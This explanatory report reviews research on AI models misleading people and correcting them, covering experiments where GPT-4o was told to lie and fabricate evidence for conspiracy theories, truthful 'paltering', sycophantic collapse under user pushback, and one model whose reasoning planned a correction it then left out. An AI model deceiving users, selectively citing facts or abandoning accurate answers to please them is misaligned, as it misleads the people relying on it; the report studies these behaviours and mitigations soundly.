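It is reasonable to give more weight to a more accurate fact-checker. It is also reasonable to discount an AI that cites authority without giving reasons, because the reader then has little reason to believe the correction except trust in the AI.

The response to the partisan warnings is harder to defend. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, though both were about to talk to the same model. Participants couldn't know this, and someone who believes a warning has good reason to be cautious. But the warnings weakened the corrections even when participants' misconceptions went against their own party's position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then find it arguing against rent control. That argument should be more convincing because it goes against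 the AI's supposed bias. If the warning makes this person harder to persuade, they are probably reacting to the AI as an opponent instead of working out how its bias would affect this answer.

Labelling the partner as human is an intermediate case. A person may sensibly trust a journalist more than a chatbot, but in Ballot and colleagues' study the same model wrote the replies under either label. By the coin-toss test, the label should stop affecting participants' beliefs once they learn that it was assigned at random.

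Whether or not the distrust is reasonable, people who hear different things about an AI will hold different beliefs after the same correction. A developer can keep the wording of a correction constant but has much less control over what politicians and the media say about the AI. President Trump, for example, has often called AI "woke". If such descriptions work like the warnings in the experiment, they could weaken an AI's corrections among his supporters even if nobody disputes the facts.

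## If an AI misleads people first and corrects them later, where do they end up?

When an AI misled people about a conspiracy theory and another AI then corrected them, they ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But they still believed it more than people who had only heard an AI argue against it, by about 6 points in one experiment and 10 in another. Both experiments are from the study by Costello and colleagues in which one participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10. Most participants' beliefs changed much less.

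### Two conversations and three ratings

The study included 3,996 Americans across four experiments. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true. The first three experiments included only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, so everyone's confidence could rise or fall. A random half then talked with a model that argued for the theory, and the other half talked with a model that argued against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

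The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The second, with 814 people, used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

After the conversation, participants rated the theory again. The misled group then read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, and answered questions to show they understood it. Next they talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to correct each false claim in as much detail as possible. They then rated the theory a third time. In these two experiments, the other group had only one conversation and gave two ratings.

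### Where the two routes ended

| Change in average belief (0 to 100) | Safeguards removed | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Second AI then corrects it | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Misled and corrected, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Argued out of the theory, compared with the start | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Gap between the two routes | 6.3 | 9.7 |

In the first experiment, both groups started at about 55. The misled group rose to about 69 and then fell to 49, while the other group fell straight to 43. The changes don't add up exactly because the published figures come from different statistical models.

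The gap in the last row is the difference between averages that Costello and colleagues published, but they did not test it. Their margins of error suggest a gap of roughly 4 to 9 points in the first experiment and 7 to 13 in the second, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In both experiments, the correction undid the average harm of the misleading conversation, but the people it corrected missed much of the benefit that the other group got from a single conversation with an AI that argued against the theory from the start. In the first experiment, undoing the harm alone would have returned average belief to 55, and matching the other group's benefit would have lowered it to 43. People ended about halfway between the two. In the second experiment, they got only a quarter of the way from their starting level to where the other group ended.

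The third rating covered only the theory the person had discussed. The misleading conversations had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned, and the researchers didn't measure those beliefs again after the correction. Some of that increase may have remained, since people often keep conclusions they drew from a claim after giving up the claim.

### Why the gap may not come from order

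One group had two conversations and the other had one, and nobody heard the case against a theory before the case for it. The difference between the groups could therefore come from what people heard rather than the order in which they heard it.

One of the AIs that opposed the theory could use any argument that might persuade the participant, while the other had to rebut what an earlier AI had said in favour of it. Conversations contained about 13 checkable claims on average, and in the first experiment the fact-check classed 26.5% of those made in favour of a theory as clearly false. If the correcting AI dealt mainly with the false claims, the participant still had the others as reasons to believe the theory. The corrective conversation may also have been shorter, because participants could end it after one message, but the first conversation required at least two.

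The AI that argued against the theory was also free to lie, and 11.8% of its claims in the first experiment were clearly false. This probably explains little of the gap, because when the researchers told the model to be truthful in the third experiment, it lowered belief by almost as much.

Telling people that the AI had misled them could have affected the result in either direction. The notice gave them strong evidence that the earlier arguments were worthless, and some may have lowered their ratings because they could see that the researchers wanted them to. Either effect would have narrowed the gap. But people who have just learned that one AI deceived them may be warier of the next, which would make the correction less effective. They had some reason to feel let down, because before the notice they had rated their AI's arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.11 against 3.84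 out of 5) and had found the AI more collaborative. Their trust in AI had also risen by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group.

Outside an experiment, a chatbot rarely discloses that it has misled someone. The person might instead ask another chatbot a week later and get a conflicting answer. The experiments don't show how well a correction would work in that situation.

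Everyone gave their last rating right after a conversation, so the gap could still change with time, and there is some reason to expect it to grow. Brashier and colleagues argue that people remember a false headline longer than the tag that corrected it. If people also remember an AI's false arguments longer than the rebuttal, the misled group's belief would gradually rise again. The other group has no such arguments to remember, and in the 2024 dialogue experiments the average effect of arguing people out of a theory lasted at least two months.

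### When both groups get a correction

The fourth experiment, with the remaining 1,272 participants, gave both groups a corrective conversation, which removed one of these differences. Costello and colleagues report that the corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations and preserved the effect of the conversations that argued against the theory.

The correction could have reversed one effect and preserved the other whether or not the two groups ended at the same belief. For example, both would be true if the misled group finished 4 points below its starting level and the other group finished 12 below, but the groups would still end 8 points apart.

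Matching endpoints would be good evidence that a correction can remove the influence of an earlier deception, but they wouldn't show that order is irrelevant, because this experiment also had no group that heard the honest case before the misleading one. Its design is closer to the standard experiment on continued influence.

Participants in the experiment also wrote mock social media posts. Their posts improved greatly when the AI argued against a theory but changed little when it argued for one, a difference that did not appear in the belief ratings. People may come to believe something a bit more without being willing to repeat it in public. A misleading AI might therefore do less damage to what people tell others than to what they privately believe.

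GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. The safeguards on ordinary GPT-4o did not lead to similar refusals, so how often an AI misleads people in the first place depends a good deal on which model they use.

### Misleading people with true facts

A correction is easiest to write when the AI has said something false. In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a theory. In conversations promoting a theory, 5.9% of claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment.

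When instructed to be truthful, the model still raised belief by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6) when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 points (8.7 to 13.3) when it argued against. People who started at about the same level therefore ended more than 15 points apart, although the AI said very little that was false. Without the instruction, the difference was about 25 points.

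The 4.6-point average probably understates how much an AI could raise belief with true statements if it kept arguing for the theory. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that the truthful model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average, which implies that the others raised it by an average of about 8 points.

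An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a factory secretly dumped waste in a river, and that ten relevant facts are known. Three of them, such as a missing inspection report, are each twice as likely if the theory is true. The other seven, such as clean water samples, are each half as likely if it is true. Multiplying the odds by each ratio gives these results:

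| True facts the person hears | Final odds | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| The three that favour the theory | 8 | 89% |
| The seven that count against it | 1/128 | Under 1% |
| All ten, in any order | 1/16 | 6% |

An AI could take this person to 89% without saying anything false. This is called paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It isn't framing in the strict sense, because the facts differ. Someone at 89% and someone at under 1% may both have reasoned correctly from what they heard, if they had no reason to suspect the AI was choosing facts to suit one side. A person who knew the AI was arguing a case would ask what it had left out, but the participants had learned only that they would be talking with an AI assistant.

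A fact-checker looking for false statements would find nothing to correct in the first row. To bring the person down to 6%, a correction has to supply the seven missing facts. The corrective AI in these experiments seems to have done more than rebut falsehoods. According to the earlier version of the paper, belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment, where the first AI had said little that was untrue.

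The order makes no difference here to a person who follows Bayes' rule, as long as they eventually hear all ten facts. But many people will stop after the first conversation, so the AI's choice of which true facts to mention first decides what they believe, even if it would have mentioned the others later.

### Swapping the order of two AI explanations

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests order more directly. GPT-4o wrote two short explanations of why a claim might be true or false. One was about the claim's language, such as emotional wording, and the other was about the speaker, including their job and record of accuracy. The explanations sometimes disagreed, so one of them pointed to the wrong answer. Participants had to judge the claim themselves, without an overall verdict from the AI.

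In the first experiment, 45 people judged claims about COVID-19 and then saw two conflicting explanations. Whether the accurate one came first had no significant effect on how often they changed their minds. This comparison is fairly close to testing whether it matters if an AI misleads people before or after informing them. But the group was small, and both explanations appeared on the screen together. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that showing them together may have made the order manipulation too weak to have an effect.

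In the second experiment, with 231 people, participants saw one explanation, judged the claim, and then saw the other and judged it again. The researchers recorded whether people were right, and also calculated a score that took their confidence into account. For COVID-19 claims, the averages were:

| Explanations and measure | Language first | Speaker first |
|---|---|---|
| Agree: correct answers | 74% | 69% |
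| Agree: score including confidence (0 to 100) | 37 | 69 |
| Disagree: correct answers | 32% | 35% |
| Disagree: score including confidence (0 to 100) | 29 | 18 |

The order of the explanations made no significant difference to the share of correct answers, or to the confidence score averaged over pairs that agreed and pairs that didn't. But starting with the speaker gave much better confidence scores when the explanations agreed and somewhat worse scores when they didn't, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = .001). There was no such interaction for political claims.

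The result suggests that order can change how sure people are without changing which answer they choose. Studies that use only true-or-false questions could miss this, which is a good reason to measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

The finding needs to be replicated, however, because the published figures don't fit together well. Average confidence scores differed by about 10 points between the two orders. With about 40 people in each group and so little reported variation, a difference that large should have been clearly significant, but the article reports that it was far from significant. The experiment also compared two kinds of explanation, not a falsehood and its correction.

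### A cleaner experiment

Maria's and Daniel's routes differed in both order and tone. A better experiment would add the two missing combinations, so that each order appears with each tone:

| | Blunt correction | Gentle correction |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood first | Maria's route | Missing |
| Correction first | Missing | Daniel's route |

The difference would be due to order if people who heard the falsehood first ended with higher belief ratings whichever tone they got, and to tone if the blunt correction left people with higher ratings in both orders.

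Every group should read the same fixed messages instead of talking with a model. This should not weaken the correction too much, since Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that a single tailored message also worked. Half the participants would read the correction before the falsehood, so it would have to make sense on its own and couldn't begin with "What you have just read is wrong."

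The experiment would also need control groups that saw only the falsehood, only the correction, or neither. The two messages should come within a few minutes of each other, and participants should rate the claim immediately, after a week and after a month. Researchers could apply the coin-toss test by telling half the participants that the order and wording were chosen at random.

The belief-adjustment model gives an estimate of where people end up. In the first experiment on misleading AIs, the case for the theory removed about 30% of people's remaining doubt, and the correction then removed about 28% of their belief. Starting from a belief of 55, applying these shares in that order gives a final belief of 49, and applying them in the opposite order gives 58. If people update this way, order would change the final belief by about 8 points, whereas Bayes' rule predicts no difference when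 the messages carry the same evidence in both orders. The estimate is rough because a correction that came first couldn't reveal a deception that hadn't happened yet, and might be less persuasive.

#### How many people it would take

For an equivalence test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and Δ is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.645, the usual threshold for each of the two one-sided tests. For a 90% chance of success, z₂ is also 1.645, because each test can then fail 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 and a margin of 3 points:

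n = 2 × 20² × 3.29² / 3² ≈ 960

A standard deviation of 20 is realistic, because the margins of error in the first experiment on misleading AIs imply that individual belief changes had a standard deviation of about 17 in one group and 24 in the other.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 5 points would require about 350 people per group, while a margin of 1 point would require almost 8,700. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If the routes differ by 1 point, showing that they differ by less than 3 takes about 1,700 people per group.

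With 960 people in each of the four combinations, the experiment would need 3,840 participants, not counting control groups. That is nearly as many as all four experiments on misleading AIs had in total. Researchers could halve that number by averaging over tone when testing order, and over order when testing tone. But an average can hide opposite effects, as it did with the COVID-19 explanations. Showing that order has the same effect for both tones, to within 3 points, would take about 1,920 people in each combination.

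If 14% of people drop out before the last rating, as happened in the two-month follow-up of the 2024 dialogue study, each group has to start with about 1,120 people to end with 960. Recording everyone's belief at the start and adjusting for it would reduce the number needed by about a third if first and last ratings had a correlation of 0.6.

The delayed ratings also create an ethical problem. Half the participants would hear the falsehood last, and the researchers couldn't correct it until the final rating a month later. Costello and colleagues avoided this by correcting people before they left, so their experiments can't show what happens later. A study could use harmless claims or invented events instead, but people would probably care less about them than about a conspiracy theory they half believe.

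## Does an AI give the same correction whatever the order and wording of the conversation?

An AI often doesn't give the same correction when the order or wording of the conversation changes. Language models usually correct a false claim when someone asks about it directly, but many drop the correction if the person keeps disagreeing, or don't make it at all if the claim is part of a larger request.

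Most of the experiments on people can't show whether an AI's correction stays the same across differently ordered or worded conversations, because the researchers fixed the model's task in advance. In the 2024 dialogues by Costello and colleagues, for example, the model had instructions to persuade participants, whatever they wrote. People who use an ordinary chatbot seldom give it such an instruction, so their own questions and objections shape its answers much more.

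Suppose Maria and Daniel would respond identically to any message. A full correction would lower either one's belief from 70 to 40, while a correction conceding that a drink helps some people would lower it only to 55. If Maria objects to the chatbot's first answer and gets the concession, while Daniel doesn't object and gets the full correction, they end 15 points apart. An experiment with fixed messages would not detect this gap. For two people to reach the same belief, the AI has to correct them consistently, and they have to respond consistently to its corrections.

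### Why a model agrees with people who are wrong

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have linked it to a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people choose.

Training a model on people's ratings can make its corrections depend on whether the user states a false belief. Suppose people rate the answers to their own questions. Among those who think an alcoholic drink before bed helps them sleep, 80% prefer an answer that agrees with them. Among those with no opinion, 90% prefer the accurate answer. Training on these choices rewards the model for agreeing with users who state the myth and for answering everyone else accurately. The model can therefore answer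 neutral questions accurately and still fail to correct the people who believe the myth, who need correction most.

Users seem to prefer and trust AI systems that agree with them too readily, according to a Science Media Centre Spain commentary on research into sycophancy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a review article, cites evidence that training models to be "warm" can increase their error rates by 10–30%.

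### When the user keeps disagreeing

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well AI answers questions about climate change. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine datasets, in 13 languages, and included 656 questions about climate policy (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026). They also challenged correct answers from 15 of the models. The challenges began with simple disagreement and moved on to claims of expertise and fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026).

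Under pressure, all 15 models eventually confirmed false statements about climate, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that these statements included the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. One of the report's lead authors came close to saying in an interview that models abandon eight in ten correct answers when challenged, but accuracy would then have fallen by far more than 35 points. Simple disagreement accounts for about 25 to 28 points of the fall, and everything that followed for only 6 or 7, if few answers changed back.

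Giving way to simple disagreement is also the hardest response to defend, because "I don't think that's right" gives the model almost no evidence about the climate. An expert's opinion or a new study would be some evidence if it were genuine. But the test doesn't show that fabricated evidence is less effective than plain disagreement, because the fabricated evidence came last, after the most easily changed answers had already changed.

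*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested longer disagreements. It gave each model 100 questions that assumed something false. A second language model played a user who was sure of the false assumption, never conceded and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The researchers recorded a collapse when the tested model stated the falsehood as true, without qualification.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
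|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2 to 8 questions that each model got wrong at the start. Few people would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn results are probably closer to ordinary use. Even after five turns, the results differ greatly between people who accept the first answer and people who dispute it.

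The models often still had the right information when they agreed with a user's false claim. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights use weight sensors. Its reasoning before that reply described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Where Tang and colleagues could examine a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed.

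Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 sampled replies. The simulated user was also unusually stubborn and inventive, and pressure that adapted to the model's replies caused many more collapses than prewritten scripts did.

Repeating a falsehood without arguing for it has much less effect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in 4 of its 5,000 responses (0.08%), and ChatGPT 3.5 did so in 12.3% of its responses. The other models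 were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. All seven came out by January 2025, and ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022.

ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations, models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a user's final impression could depend on when they stopped asking.

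These percentages look far better than those in *SPINE*, but Rodriguez and colleagues counted responses, while Tang and colleagues counted conversations. A model that affirmed a falsehood only in the last of 50 responses would have done so in just 2% of its responses, even if this happened in all 100 conversations.

The Arizona researchers also tried 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending with insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most persuadable, but in *Study*, the university's own account, Kelley attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

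### When the user never asks whether the claim is true

A user can also prevent a correction without disagreeing with anything, for example by asking a chatbot to write a cheerful leaflet about how a drink before bed improves sleep. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested requests of this kind with 300 false claims and eight models. They presented each claim alone, then inside a task with background, a required format and an instruction discouraging extra commentary.

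GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10% when they were part of a task. The figures were 99% and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 99% and 80% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the most consistent model. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and models typically failed within one to four attempts. The lower figures therefore seem to be the share of claims that a model corrected in every version, which is a stricter test than a single request. The user had also discouraged comments, so the models were partly following instructions, though a user who doesn't know the claim is false has no way to tell that a comment is needed.

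A question can also contain a false claim. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives the example of asking how many people live in London, "capital of France". The small model Minerva-7B made 18 errors when questions assumed a falsehood and asked about something else. It made between one and four when prompts presented the same falsehoods in other ways and then asked for the truth.

An AI's correction can also depend on how users present themselves and what they ask for. In *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models*, Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of 320 prompts about misinformation and coded 2,560 responses from four models. Corrections were less likely and less effective when the user claimed to be an expert, wanted something creative or sounded closed-minded. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had 74% lower odds of giving a strong correction than Claude Sonnet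 4.5. If Claude gave strong corrections 80% of the time, for example, Gemini would give them about 51% of the time.

The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports a similar problem in a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which asked chatbots about climate while posing as users with different outlooks. Grok and ChatGPT answered inconsistently, and Grok gave climate denial content to the user who seemed hostile to science.

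### The same evidence, a different verdict

AI fact-checkers often search for evidence and then base a verdict on it, but the same evidence doesn't guarantee the same verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a test in which ten models read identical evidence about the same claims. On one of the three sets of claims, AVeriTeC, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 72%, so they must have disagreed about many of the claims. No model was best on all three sets. Models sometimes contradicted their own assessment of the evidence, calling a claim true when every passage they had assessed with confidence counted against it, or false when every such passage supported it.

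The order of the evidence can also change the correction. Models use information better in some parts of a long prompt than in others, and *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) cites research showing that this affects fact-checking too. Two people whose searches return the same articles in a different order may therefore get different verdicts.

A model's accuracy also varies with the language of the question. In the UNESCO and University College London tests, models averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Global Issues. If the questions were the same in each language, models must have answered at least one in ten correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. Translation is supposed to preserve the facts, so this is close to a pure framing effect, though it occurs in the AI rather than the person.

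### What developers can do

Telling a model to correct errors helps little. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models maths problems in which the user supplied wrong equations. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on problems it could otherwise solve fell from 98% to 86%. An instruction to correct the user's mistakes raised it only to 88%.

The timing of the correction mattered more. When the researchers inserted an accurate correction into the model's step-by-step reasoning, it worked best near the beginning. A model generates each step from the steps before it, so an early mistake affects the later calculations. For people reading the warehouse fire story, an immediate correction showed no advantage over a later one, though that experiment was small.

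Feng and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected the mistake, and its accuracy rose to 96%. This is good evidence that training can help, but a wrong equation is easier to check than most claims in the news, and nobody pressed the model to accept the error.

Consistency training applies a similar idea to pressure from users. Developers train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user adds an irrelevant cue, such as an opinion. But the model should still change its answer when the user supplies good evidence, or it will also keep its wrong answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training examples that separate pressure from evidence. In some, a user claims to be a Nobel laureate and insists on one view of an economic policy, but the right response follows an accompanying text that gives evidence for the opposite view.

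Developers can also intervene while the model is running. Chen and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's internal activity when it corrected a claim and when it simply did the task, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0% to 58% in their tests. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside companies can't use it on a model they reach only through its developer's website.

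A simpler precaution is to check an answer in a fresh conversation, without the argument that produced it. When Rodriguez and colleagues did this with false statements that models had affirmed under repetition, most models corrected them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four.

Retrieving evidence from a fixed set of trusted sources removes the differences that come from searching, but the ten models disagreed even though they read identical evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, likewise concludes that retrieval and verification can reduce errors but that no single measure is enough.

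Developers can also test whether a model's verdict stays the same when a claim is reworded. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes scoring a claim across several paraphrases, and a preliminary experiment with a small model suggests that this makes claim-checking more robust. Such tests need a baseline, because a model may give different verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) measures this by running each prompt three times and counting how often all three verdicts match.

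A similar check is to vary the order of the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a vote of five, in which a model receives the same evidence five times in different orders. Suppose a claim is either true or false, and a model reaches the right verdict in 80% of the possible orders. Two people who each ask once, with the evidence in a random order, will get the same verdict 68% of the time. If each instead takes the majority verdict from five random orders, they will agree about 89% of the time, and the verdict will be right 94% of the time. But if the model is right in only 40% of orders, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32% and makes its wrong answer more consistent.
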